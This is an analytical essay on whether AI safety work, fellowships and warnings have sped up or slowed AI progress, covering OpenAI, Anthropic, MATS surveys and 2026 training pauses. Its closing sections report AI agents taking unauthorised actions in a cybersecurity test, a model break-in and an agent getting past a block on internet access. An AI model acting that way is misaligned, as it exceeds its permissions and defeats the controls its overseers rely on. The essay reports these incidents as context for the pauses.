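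Paul Christiano usually thinks people exaggerate how much safety researchers speed up AI. He guessed that if a tenth of all AI researchers worked on safety and ignored the side effects, they would accelerate progress by less than 1 per cent. But he considered GPT-3 a much more plausible source of acceleration. In his view, AI researchers consistently overrate clever ideas and underrate spending more money on bigger models. He thought some people who cared about safety helped to correct this mistake sooner than others would have. He stressed that they were deliberately doing something they expected to be a big advance in capabilities, so the speed-up wasn't an accidental by-product of their research.

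This concession matters because someone who acts on an idea that most of the field rejects may be years ahead of the next person to try it.

### How other companies responded

GPT-2 helped OpenAI pay for GPT-3. Hao reports that in 2019 most of Microsoft's leaders were ready to invest in OpenAI, but Bill Gates was unconvinced. He wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them, so OpenAI's robotic hand and game-playing system didn't impress him. In April some researchers flew to Seattle to show him an enlarged version of GPT-2, which persuaded him enough for the $1 billion deal to go through. If this account is right, the model's abilities did more to win the investment than OpenAI's warnings about misuse.

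OpenAI began offering GPT-3 to software developers in June 2020. By then, Geoffrey Irving had moved from OpenAI's safety team to DeepMind and circulated a memo there in favour of larger language models. GPT-3 led DeepMind to put more resources into them. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, urged his division to pool its computing power and train one giant model, but Google's leaders didn't adopt his plan until ChatGPT alarmed them. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their researchers.

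In China, Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu added large language models to their research without dropping other projects. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in the country could have raised $1 billion for the technology without explaining what it would be good for. ChatGPT showed that there was a market for large language models.

Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (2022) that GPT-3 had drawn much more attention to large language models and created "somewhat of a competitive spirit" around them. In March 2026 he added a note withdrawing many of the post's opinions and warning that OpenAI's leaders tend to mislead people. The note doesn't much weaken his remark about GPT-3, because that remark didn't flatter OpenAI.

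But Ellen's claim that no other company was prepared to train models on this scale is too strong. Microsoft announced a language model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, three months before the GPT-3 paper. Huawei had one with 200 billion by April 2021, and Google had one with 540 billion by April 2022, both well before ChatGPT. The Huawei and Google models may have been responses to GPT-3, so they show that other companies could follow quickly, but not that they would have gone first.

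### Whether it would have happened anyway

Amodei's team expected another company to scale up language models soon if OpenAI didn't. Microsoft's model offers some support for this. It came out a year after GPT-2 and had about 11 times as many parameters. At that rate of growth, someone would have reached GPT-3's size by early 2021, less than a year after OpenAI did. But Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and built on the success of GPT-2, so the delay could have been much longer if OpenAI had built neither GPT-2 nor GPT-3.

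Judging by the years after GPT-3, rapid scaling doesn't seem to have been inevitable. Gwern Branwen later observed that other companies had caught up with GPT-3, but nobody had made another hundredfold jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He thought the relevant companies didn't truly believe in scaling and weren't willing to pay for it.

Estimates of how much longer a product like ChatGPT would have taken without OpenAI vary widely. Ellen guesses at least a few years. A commenter on LessWrong suggested three to seven years, because OpenAI had made two unusual bets, on scaling up GPT-2 and on RLHF, and few other organisations could have made either. The commenter got these numbers by "eyeballing" and asked for better ones. Another commenter thought Google and others were only about six months from releasing similar products.

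The estimates differ partly because they use different counterfactuals. The longer ones remove OpenAI's decisions from GPT-2 onwards, whereas the six-month estimate starts from the state of AI in late 2022 and removes only the release of ChatGPT. Both could be roughly right if OpenAI's earlier work had already brought Google to where it was in late 2022.

Conjecture, an AI company co-founded by Connor Leahy, objects to this line of defence. Its *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* disputes Christiano's claim that RLHF mattered little because other methods were nearly as good. It argues that advancing capabilities is much more harmful than it appears, even when others would soon do similar work, and that a merely plausible argument isn't enough to justify it. One reason to agree is that each new competitor changes what the others do. A successful lab shows investors and rivals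 what is possible, so people who say progress is inevitable may be helping to cause it.

### Whether leading gives time for safety

Amodei's other argument was that a careful developer with a long lead could stop to make its models safe before releasing them. That works only if the developer can keep its lead and decide when to release the model. OpenAI's safety team could do neither. OpenAI published its scaling laws and a detailed paper on GPT-3, and opened the model to customers about two weeks after the paper appeared. Ellen writes that Amodei hadn't intended this and apparently felt that Altman had misled him.

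GPT-4 is a better example in the labs' defence. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and spent about six months making it safer before releasing it in March 2023. But Microsoft had already released a version of it in February, as Bing's Sydney chatbot. A lab that depends on a larger company for chips and money may not be able to hold back its own model.

Anthropic also makes a scientific case for working on the most capable models. In *Core views*, it argues that some of the most serious safety problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods don't work on small models. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model judges and improves its own answers using a written list of principles, so it has to be fairly capable for its judgements to be useful.

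Christiano found this case for scaling unpersuasive. He thought safety researchers should do the work that suits today's models, prepare for larger ones, and study those when they arrive. Later researchers could usually make the same discoveries as the first people to study a new model, though being first is tempting because the easy discoveries are still there.

Extra years may also help little if researchers have nothing realistic to study. Another LessWrong commenter thought most alignment research from before large language models had been a dead end, partly because researchers had expected advanced AI to behave more like an ordinary computer program. If so, safety researchers would largely have wasted the years they lost because of OpenAI.

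The reply was that the important period is between the first realistic test systems and dangerous AI. If dangerous AI always comes about ten years after the first good language models, then building those models three years early brings the danger three years closer and gives researchers no extra time with realistic systems. The person replying thought a roughly fixed gap was most likely, because language models are useful enough to attract the money for whatever comes next. OpenAI's early start would have helped only if it had lengthened the gap.

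### The hardware overhang

Some people at OpenAI thought that starting early would make the later stages of AI development slower. Computer chips get cheaper and more powerful every year. If nobody used them to train large models for a decade, a stock of unused computing power, called a hardware overhang, would build up, and the first company to try could scale up suddenly. Branwen argued that GPT-3 used up one kind of overhang, the computing power that a fairly small corporate research budget could already buy.

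In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wrote that it would be much better for the training of transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. A company already spending $10 billion can't easily spend a hundred times more the following year, whereas one that has spent only $100 million might. Altman similarly argued in February 2023 that shorter timelines were more likely to lead to a gradual transition because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

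How much OpenAI sped up AI depends on what limits progress. If progress depended only on cheap computing power, powerful AI would arrive when chips became cheap enough, whatever OpenAI did. GPT-3 would then have shown people the technology earlier without making the final stage arrive sooner. But if progress depended only on new ideas and on people willing to test them, each early success would make all later advances come sooner. The LessWrong commenter who described these two extremes thought the real world was closer to the second, and therefore judged OpenAI harshly.

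Christiano thought the overhang effect was real and probably outweighed the extra research that the small AI safety community would have done if AI had progressed more slowly. But he thought it was wrong to speed up AI on those grounds, because a delay would also have given that community more time to grow.

The argument also treats the supply of chips as fixed. Ellen points out that demand from AI companies led Microsoft to build more data centres and Nvidia to make more chips. Altman later sought money for new chip factories, including from the United Arab Emirates. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts these plans with his earlier argument. A much larger supply of chips would allow faster scaling in the final stage, the danger Altman had said he wanted to reduce.

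In 2023 several people on LessWrong tried to estimate how much the safety and effective altruism communities had sped up AGI, including by helping to found labs. One thought that without those communities, progress would have started later but caught up quickly, because video games would still have driven improvements in graphics chips. Even if progress had started ten years later, this person expected AGI to be delayed by less than four years. Someone else estimated the speed-up at about five years. Oliver Habryka thought there was only about a 3 per cent chance that it was more than a decade, because computing power would eventually have become so cheap that somebody would have tried to build AGI.

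These figures are far larger than the weeks Christiano and Habryka attributed to ChatGPT, mainly because they cover a decade of influence rather than a single product. Nobody showed a calculation for any of them. The argument about cheap chips does give a reason to expect that AGI's arrival date moved less than ChatGPT's, because companies that started late would have had better hardware to help them catch up.

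### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic's defenders argue that a careful lab can lead its competitors to take safety more seriously, an idea Amodei calls a "race to the top". In its early years the company also tried to avoid speeding up AI. It wrote in *Core views* that it generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it.

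By holding Claude back, Anthropic gave up a chance at the fame and investment that went to OpenAI after ChatGPT. Christiano praised the decision, noting that Anthropic had a very similar chatbot and had generated almost no excitement about it. But OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic then began to offer Claude to customers, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A lab that holds back only until its rivals catch up largely lets the least cautious of them decide when it releases its own models.

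Anthropic's ambitions soon became more obvious. In April 2023, a month after it published *Core views*, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had told investors it planned to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the most powerful AI of the time. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which became popular with programmers, and that October it was early to offer a model that could operate a computer. Ellen admits that neither release was a major advance on existing models, so Anthropic could say it had kept to its original approach.

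That became much harder to say once Anthropic was trying to lead. When it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model the best in the world for coding, agents and computer use. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to make up most of the frontier AI market. Before its share sale, Anthropic also told investors that it plans to use AI to improve AI, which is an attempt to advance capabilities faster.

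Anthropic now defends its position as a "calculated bet". In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, it argues that if powerful AI is coming anyway, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier. *Core views* already used this reasoning in 2023, when it described the need to study frontier models and called the trade-off with acceleration a "balancing act". Anthropic never promised to stay behind its rivals, but it no longer shows much of its early reluctance to advance the frontier.

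The best evidence for a race to the top is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stricter safety measures to more dangerous capabilities. In their recorded conversation, the co-founders say that in late 2022 Amodei and Christiano first discussed a single limit on scaling that would hold until researchers had solved certain safety problems. They then replaced it with a series of thresholds. Christiano developed the idea outside Anthropic because other companies seemed less likely to copy a rival's policy. Anthropic published its version in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks by May 2024.

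Anthropic therefore probably influenced its competitors' safety policies, but this may not have slowed them down. Habryka complained that the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" implied that an AI company should keep scaling by default. Anthropic's commercial success also pressures its rivals to release better models sooner, however careful Anthropic is.

Some people think the safety-motivated labs were still worth the lost time. One commenter expected that without DeepMind and OpenAI, AGI would have come from finance, or from a company like Facebook or Microsoft with little interest in the risks. Ellen replies that such a company would at least have been clearly reckless, and thinks the safety community found it hard to oppose scaling because its own trusted members were doing it.

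### Removing one lab in 2026

Closing a lab today would affect the pace of AI much less than closing OpenAI in 2018 would have. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), Scott Alexander estimates that removing any one company would slow AI down by less than 10 per cent, and only if the company kept anyone else from using its researchers and chips. He thinks they would more likely go to competitors, which would speed AI up because the leading project would have more of both.

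The square-root formula for research computing gives a similar answer. Suppose four labs have equal computing power and, for simplicity, work as a single research effort. If one closes and its chips stand idle, the pace falls to √0.75, or about 87 per cent, of its earlier level. If the other labs get half of its chips, the pace falls to about 94 per cent, and if they get all of them, it doesn't fall. In reality the labs also duplicate much of each other's research, so losing one matters even less.

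A LessWrong commenter was more optimistic about stopping several labs at once, guessing that AGI would take 5–10 years longer if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stopped. The commenter's main evidence was o1, a model OpenAI released in September 2024 that reasons at length before answering. Many researchers had already thought of training models this way, but other companies invested heavily only after OpenAI showed that it worked. The commenter also doubted former employees would rebuild the labs, since many good researchers can't run a company and the rest would be scattered among smaller companies.

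The example of o1 suggests that a leading lab can still make some advances sooner than its rivals would have. But DeepSeek released a comparable model only four months later. A lab might have brought an idea forward by years when no other lab believed in it, but the gain will usually be months when several well-funded rivals are close behind.

There were few such rivals in 2018. If OpenAI had closed then, its researchers would mostly have gone to companies with other priorities, and its donors would have had no similar lab to support. Today its researchers and donors could all move to another company with nearly the same plan. So OpenAI's early work could have brought AI forward by years even if closing OpenAI now would delay it by only weeks or months.

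Governments apply the same reasoning to whole countries. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." This argument has some force now that several Chinese companies train strong models, but it would have been a poor reason to hurry in 2020 if Hao is right about how Chinese companies and investors behaved before ChatGPT.

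## How safety recruitment and training supply researchers to capabilities work

Some of the many thousands of people who work for AI companies got into AI through programmes meant to reduce its risks.

### From a reading group to a lab

People often start in AI safety by joining a university group, such as a reading group on AI risk. In 2023 Coefficient Giving asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Asya Bergal, who makes field-building grants there, reports that 25 per cent named a university group among their top four influences and 20 per cent named 80,000 Hours.

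A student who decides to work on AI risk might learn machine learning through an online course and then a bootcamp, where she trains small language models. A capabilities team could also use her, since someone who can work out why a model gives users deceptive answers can probably also work out why it fails at long division.

Next she wins a place on a fellowship, a few months of paid research under an experienced mentor. The largest such fellowship is MATS, which began in 2021 as a part-time project by Stanford students. It now offers 12 weeks with a mentor from a lab such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as METR, plus a $15,000 stipend, housing and $12,000 for computing. She leaves with a paper, a reference and contacts, all of which would also help her get a job on a capabilities team.

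Safety jobs are hard to get, though. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) projects that 2,000–2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked full-time in the field a year earlier. The field has too few senior researchers to supervise them all, so employers wait for candidates who need little supervision. One former MATS fellow had been applying for safety jobs for years and was starting to doubt it was worthwhile.

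A frontier lab can offer the student much more money. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* points out that AI companies can pay employees millions of dollars, which safety organisations can't match. A lab job is also prestigious and gives access to better models and more computing power. A MATS fellow who was about to join Anthropic's safety researchers said they wanted to do useful alignment work, but also to build up savings and get engineering experience at a frontier lab.

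Access to the best models is a weaker reason for safety researchers to join frontier AI companies than it used to be. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that interpretability researchers can do excellent work on models anyone can download, since these are now about as capable as frontier models were a little while ago. He thought frontier models were still important for some other research, such as testing whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one.

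Even if the student applies for a safety job, she may not end up in one. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) reports that companies have suggested that applicants for safety roles try out for other roles instead. Once she works at a company, she may only have to change teams to move into capabilities work. Her pay probably includes shares that she receives gradually, which makes it expensive to leave, and her colleagues may persuade her that AI is less dangerous than she thought.

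MATS tries to discourage people who mainly want a career in AI. In 2023, it said that it paid much less than an industry internship, advertised mostly among people already interested in AI safety, and asked applicants difficult questions about the subject. It also thought most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, because the typical fellow was already a graduate student in a technical subject and only about a tenth were undergraduates.

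That is a good reason to think MATS doesn't create many new AI researchers. But "working in AI" includes jobs at banks and hospitals, and a fellow who would have taken one of those may go to a frontier lab instead. One former fellow said they probably wouldn't have gone into technical research at all without MATS, and were less than 70 per cent sure that this was a good thing.

### Hiring on a reputation for safety

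A lab with a reputation for safety may find it easier to hire people for every kind of job. An engineer who worries about AI might refuse to make models more powerful at a company she considers reckless, but agree to do the same work at one she trusts. 80,000 Hours makes a version of this argument, saying that if a company is responsible enough to be a huge force for good, helping it succeed would be very helpful, even in a role that has nothing to do with safety.

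*Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a pattern of OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers moving to Anthropic. The best-known example is Jan Leike, who co-led a large safety team at OpenAI and left in May 2024, saying that the company's safety culture had not kept pace with its products. He went to Anthropic to do safety research, so his move shows only that a reputation for safety attracts safety researchers.

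Oliver Habryka has suggested that researchers also benefit from describing the same work as both alignment and capabilities research. He thought this won them credibility with effective altruists, who have "a surprisingly strong talent pool" and know many of the top capabilities researchers socially.

A lab's reputation for safety speeds up AI most if it attracts people who would otherwise have refused to work for any frontier lab, not just engineers who would have joined a rival. A survey could estimate how many people are in the first group by asking recent hires on capabilities teams what they would have done if the lab had shown no interest in safety.

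### What alumni surveys have found

In 2024, MATS surveyed people who had taken part in its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. It received 72 replies, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of those who replied, 49 per cent were working or interning on alignment or on methods for controlling AI, and another 29 per cent were doing independent alignment research. One person (1.4 per cent) reported working on capabilities.

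MATS first published this figure as 7 per cent, then removed two people who finished the programme too late to count and two who replied after the analysis. Adding the two late replies back gives three people out of 74, or 4.1 per cent. MATS considers the 4.1 per cent figure misleading because it leaves out the other people who replied late.

The people who didn't reply matter more, because someone who had gone to build more powerful models might be reluctant to tell a safety programme about it. The response rate was 46 per cent, which leaves about 85 people unaccounted for. If 10 per cent of them worked on capabilities, the share for all alumni would be about 6 per cent. If 20 per cent did, it would be nearly 12 per cent.

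Jobs are also hard to classify as safety or capabilities work. Some people on safety teams at labs ticked both boxes. One of the three who chose capabilities worked at Anthropic on "Pretraining", the main stage of building a language model, which is clearly capabilities work. But another described working with start-ups meant to boost AI safety. Some safety jobs at labs also involve preparing a model for release, which means making it less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions.

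Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* uses a larger dataset, the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes. About 80 per cent seemed to be working in AI safety. In reply to a reader, Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of the fellows, around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside explicit safety teams.

Some of those 30 may not have been doing capabilities work, since labs also employ lawyers, policy staff and security engineers. But the figure leaves out anyone doing capabilities work at a smaller company. Including programmes for journalists and policy researchers, who are unlikely to train models, also lowers the overall share. If all 30 came from MATS, Apart Labs and PIBBS, which are more technical and supplied 301 of the profiles, the share for those three programmes would be about 10 per cent.

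Clay describes the results as directional. He used AI tools to extract the data and did not formally define working in AI safety, and the dataset leaves out people who never mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cautions that the true share could be lower than 80 per cent, especially for short or remote programmes.

MATS also says that about 80 per cent of its 446 alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Someone at MATS has since said that in its longer-term career data, eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Together these figures imply that about 10 per cent work on capabilities, seven times the share in the 2024 survey. The figures may be based on different definitions, but 10 per cent is the more believable estimate for technical fellows, because it doesn't depend on a single reply and is close to the upper estimate from Clay's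 data.

A newer survey doesn't settle the question, because MATS (2026) describes its 123 replies, received in the third quarter of 2025, as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni. The survey is useful for learning what fellows liked about the programme, but much less useful for finding those who lost interest in safety.

Coefficient Giving's surveys from 2020 and 2023 have a similar limitation. They show that field-building changes careers. In 2023, 60 per cent of respondents named a project funded by Coefficient Giving's field-building team among their four main influences. But Coefficient Giving chose people who were doing valuable work on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Someone who learned machine learning at a safety bootcamp and then built chatbots would probably not have received the survey. The survey included some employees of AI labs, but Bergal doesn't report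 how many worked on capabilities.

Even less is known about the largest programmes. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has taught more than 7,000 people, and 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. The rest include retired people, students, civil servants and probably some capabilities researchers.

All these surveys also record careers at a single moment. A fellow who finished in 2025 has had little time to change jobs, and the offers from AI companies keep getting better. Programmes could follow each year's fellows for five or ten years, using public profiles to trace people who don't reply. They could also record what each person works on instead of relying on job titles.

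### Why a small share can matter

If 4.5 per cent of this year's 2,000–2,500 fellows take non-safety jobs at frontier labs, that is about 90–110 people. Most of them would make little difference to companies that already employ thousands. But talent is often "heavy-tailed", as 80,000 Hours points out. The best people can achieve far more than their colleagues, so one exceptional engineer could matter more than the other hundred.

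AI companies pay the most to people they expect to be exceptional, so the fellows who leave safety work may be better than average at research. If so, a survey that counts only how many leave would understate the harm.

The best people also have an outsized effect when they stay in safety. Marius Hobbhahn did MATS in early 2023 and then started Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. One alumnus told MATS that Apollo would not exist without the program. If a few people account for most of the effect on both safety and capabilities, the overall result depends heavily on who they are, and a survey of 72 people may miss them.

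Even a perfect survey of job titles could miss the most important cases. A 2019 careers survey of OpenAI's safety team would probably have counted as AI safety successes several of the people who did most to scale up language models.

### Kidd's ratio argument

In reply to people who worry about training capabilities researchers by accident, Kidd argues that each new safety researcher makes a bigger difference than each new capabilities researcher because the safety field is far smaller. In 2023 MATS estimated that one additional typical MATS fellow working on safety was worth 5–10 additional typical capabilities researchers. It reasoned that safety still had more easy problems left to solve and that most capabilities researchers were doing work it considered pointless, such as image generation.

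Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme trains another 1,000 people, half of whom go into safety work and half into capabilities work. The numbers are invented, and the surveys all suggest that far fewer than half of trainees go into capabilities work.

| | Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 to 1 |
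| Trainees split evenly | 10,500 | 1,500 | 7 to 1 |
| 850 go to capabilities, 150 to safety | 10,850 | 1,150 | 9.4 to 1 |

With an even split, the programme increases safety research by half and capabilities research by only 5 per cent. Because capabilities research starts out so much larger, the ratio of safety to capabilities research improves whenever more than one trainee in eleven chooses safety. It improves even when 85 per cent of trainees go into capabilities, as in the last row, though few donors would want to pay for a safety programme with those results.

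The ratio also leaves out time. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away, and 5 per cent more capabilities researchers would bring it almost six months closer. This probably overstates their effect. Even so, 1,500 safety researchers would do about 14,300 person-years of work before then, compared with 10,000 without the programme. But governments would have almost six months less to pass laws, and the extra safety researchers may not make up for that.

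The result depends heavily on what the trainees would have done without the programme. Suppose 400 of the 500 who went into safety would have done so anyway, while none of the 500 in capabilities would have worked in AI. The programme then added 500 capabilities researchers and lowered the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers only from about 7.1:1 to 7:1. If all 500 in capabilities would have worked there anyway, it added no capabilities researchers. MATS believes its fellows are closer to the second case, and their academic backgrounds support this.

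Finally, the argument treats safety and capabilities as separate jobs. But Kidd himself told The Cognitive Revolution that "all safety work is capabilities work", using RLHF as his example. He doubted that anyone could do useful safety research without affecting capabilities, except perhaps in a secret lab with enormous resources. Some of the 500 new safety researchers would therefore speed up AI too.

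Despite these problems, Kidd's conclusion seems right for a programme like MATS if about 10 per cent of its alumni work on capabilities. With roughly one capabilities researcher for every eight in safety, the programme would do more good than harm even if each safety researcher did only as much good as each capabilities researcher did harm. It could still be harmful overall, mainly if one of the few who go into capabilities work turns out to be extraordinarily important.

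### The closure of the Lightcone Offices

Some field-builders became worried enough to stop. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, opened a shared office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk and related causes. The office provided desks and meals for several safety organisations and MATS fellows, and about 500–600 people used it. Rent, food and contractors cost around $110,000 a month.

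In January 2023 Ben Pace, who helped run the office, announced that it would close in March. Habryka, who led Lightcone, explained that he had seen the office as fuel for an engine that was roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems, but that he no longer trusted the engine. He mainly doubted the honesty and judgement of the people around him, and the collapse of FTX two months before the announcement had greatly increased those doubts.

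He also thought the field was speeding up AI. In a list of concerns from October 2022, he wrote that knowing about the risks hadn't made people more hesitant to race towards AGI, but had "instead caused them to accelerate". To him, people worried about AI seemed responsible for a large share of the progress towards it. He suspected that thinking about AGI all day made them better at building it, though he acknowledged they might just be unusually intelligent or open to strange ideas.

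Pace's complaint was more about motives. He thought many newcomers were looking for "an interesting, well-paying job" among pleasant people, rather than acting from a deep concern about doing right. This is a reason to expect them to move to capabilities work, since a frontier lab offers the same things and pays better. He also had practical reasons for closing the office, such as the cost of managing two sites.

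Habryka was unsure of his reasoning. He wondered whether he simply disliked seeing his community become more professional and was inventing sophisticated reasons to justify the dislike. Pace interviewed the leaders of three organisations based in the office and 13 other people who used it. He became more hopeful about similar projects because he learned of benefits he hadn't known about.

The closure is good evidence that experienced field-builders took the risk seriously, but it only weakly indicates how large the risk is. Neither Habryka nor Pace said how many people had used the office and then moved to capabilities work. Habryka's strongest examples were the founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, but all three companies started before the office opened. An office that attracts hundreds of people with little screening carries different risks from a small fellowship, so his decision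 doesn't imply that MATS should close too.

### Mechanize

In April 2025, the researchers Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett left Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and launched a company called Mechanize. They said their goal was to automate all work. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI companies can train and test their models on realistic tasks. Besiroglu described the possible market as everything people earn in wages, about $60 trillion a year worldwide.

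Epoch had received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy, which supported it partly to give people worried about AI better forecasts. Many of those people were angry about the new company. Habryka said it seemed to confirm that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause, praised the founders' earlier work but thought that automating most human labour would be a huge loss for most people.

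The founders expected automation to make people much richer and didn't think they were betraying anyone. Barnett had publicly doubted the usual arguments for an AI catastrophe well before he left Epoch. The founders later argued that full automation was inevitable, and that the only choice was whether to hasten it or leave that to others.

Their case differs from that of a recruit who gives in to a high salary. Safety funders had paid people to become experts on AI progress without requiring them to share the funders' views on whether it should slow down. This has advantages for research, since an institute that hires only people worried about AI may produce biased forecasts. But it means some of the experts will eventually use what they learned to speed up AI.

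Mechanize's effect on the pace of AI is much less clear than the reactions suggest. Several other companies sell similar training environments, and the labs build their own. The founders hope the company will make people rich sooner, but they also argue that progress is inevitable. If others would automate the economy just as soon, Mechanize won't make people rich any earlier. In a survey of former safety-funded researchers, the three founders would barely raise the share who work on capabilities, but they could easily have more effect than the rest of that group combined.

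### Advice on working at frontier labs

80,000 Hours sums up its advice on working at a frontier lab as "it's complicated". In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2024), it says it updated this advice in 2024 because events over the previous year, including the attempt to remove Sam Altman and the departure of several senior safety researchers from OpenAI, had made it more concerned.

It recommends considering jobs in safety research, governance and information security, and jobs developing a company's safety policies. It advises against most other roles, including sales, fundraising and communications, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about helping them. Its rule of thumb is to avoid work whose main effects include speeding up progress towards transformative AI, though it allows exceptions.

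80,000 Hours also rejects the excuse that someone else would take the job anyway, since a company usually offers a job to the person it thinks will do it best, and the next candidate would probably do less. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that labs are short of good people. Someone who takes a lab job should therefore keep friends outside the company, save enough money to quit, and check regularly whether the work has changed.

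80,000 Hours quotes one adviser who thought capabilities jobs could be worthwhile as training. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only a six-thousandth to the total, while the experience might make that person a much better safety researcher later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this argument because people can use it to justify harmful work. The argument also assumes that the extra researcher is average and comes back to safety work.

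Critics think the advice is still too permissive. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the answer to whether they should work at a frontier lab is always "No." Its main objection is that most safety work at labs enables or excuses the building of more powerful models without solving the hardest problems. A safety researcher might make it easier for the company to keep building these models without ever working on capabilities.

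The post also disputes the usual reasons for joining:

- A lab may produce useful safety research, but it will also use that research to improve its products, and employees may be legally unable to take their discoveries elsewhere.
- An employee might hope to warn the public in an emergency, but the most important information will probably go to senior staff, and a whistleblower usually gets only one chance.
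- Labs are a poor place to learn, because anyone good enough to get a research job at one can probably do good research somewhere else.
- An employee who wants to make a lab more cautious has to gain influence there without being changed by the place, and then argue against its financial interests.

The objection about learning is weak for engineers who want to understand how labs train very large models, since few other places do this. The objection about influence is better supported, since many safety-minded people held senior positions at OpenAI and several left because they thought the company wasn't supporting their work. But an absolute "No" is hard to defend for someone who protects a model from theft, because that work does little to make the model more capable.

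Other critics complain that 80,000 Hours' job board sends readers straight to openings at labs without first explaining the risks. 80,000 Hours replied that it doesn't consider safety research at labs harmful overall. It also discloses an indirect connection to Anthropic through its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to the lab's president, Daniela Amodei.

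80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* recommends that people who already work at a frontier lab use their expertise and influence while they still have them. It reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities won clarifications and commitments. It also mentions Jade Leung, who led governance work at OpenAI and is now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. Leung's current job and Kokotajlo's scenario both came after they left OpenAI, so they are better examples of using lab experience elsewhere than of changing a lab from the inside.

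## How warnings and safety recruitment slow AI development

Warnings and safety recruitment can also slow AI development. A warning may persuade a legislator to restrict AI or a company to stop a training run, and a fellowship may attract an engineer who would otherwise have built more powerful models. These claims need the same kind of evidence as claims that safety work speeds AI up. The evidence must show that someone acted differently because of the safety work and that AI capabilities arrived later as a result.

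### The 2023 pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio.

No leading lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time. He was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to its request, so a six-month gap in OpenAI's training of larger models wouldn't have shown that the letter worked. Meanwhile, Anthropic was telling investors that it planned to build a model ten times more capable than any other.

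The letter may have had more effect on governments. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and founded an institute to test advanced models. According to Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an essay from an AI investment firm, the debate over a pause had become less intense a year later, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were letting the British institute or its American counterpart test their most powerful models before release. Such tests delay a release only if the company would have been ready sooner without them. The extinction statement and GPT-4 also contributed to the institute's founding, and GPT-4 alarmed many people who never read the letter or the statement.

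The institute eventually contributed to an actual pause in training. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. This incident and another, both reported in late July 2026, led Anthropic to stop training its unreleased models for several weeks. This is the clearest case of the 2023 warnings leading to a pause in training, although by 2026 the British government would probably have wanted to know how well AI could hack even without warnings about extinction.

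### Training pauses in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted or postponed training twice in the second half of 2026:

| Company | What stopped | How long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold afterwards | A break-in by its models, and signs that its next model, Astra, was dangerously good at hacking |
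| Anthropic, disclosed by 2 September | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents, including the one in the British test |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | An AI agent got past a block on internet access |
| Anthropic, reported 30 November | Pre-training of its next model | Until at least January 2027 | Safety and security concerns |

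Unlike the 2023 letter, these decisions stopped work that was under way or planned. It is harder to tell how much safety work influenced them.

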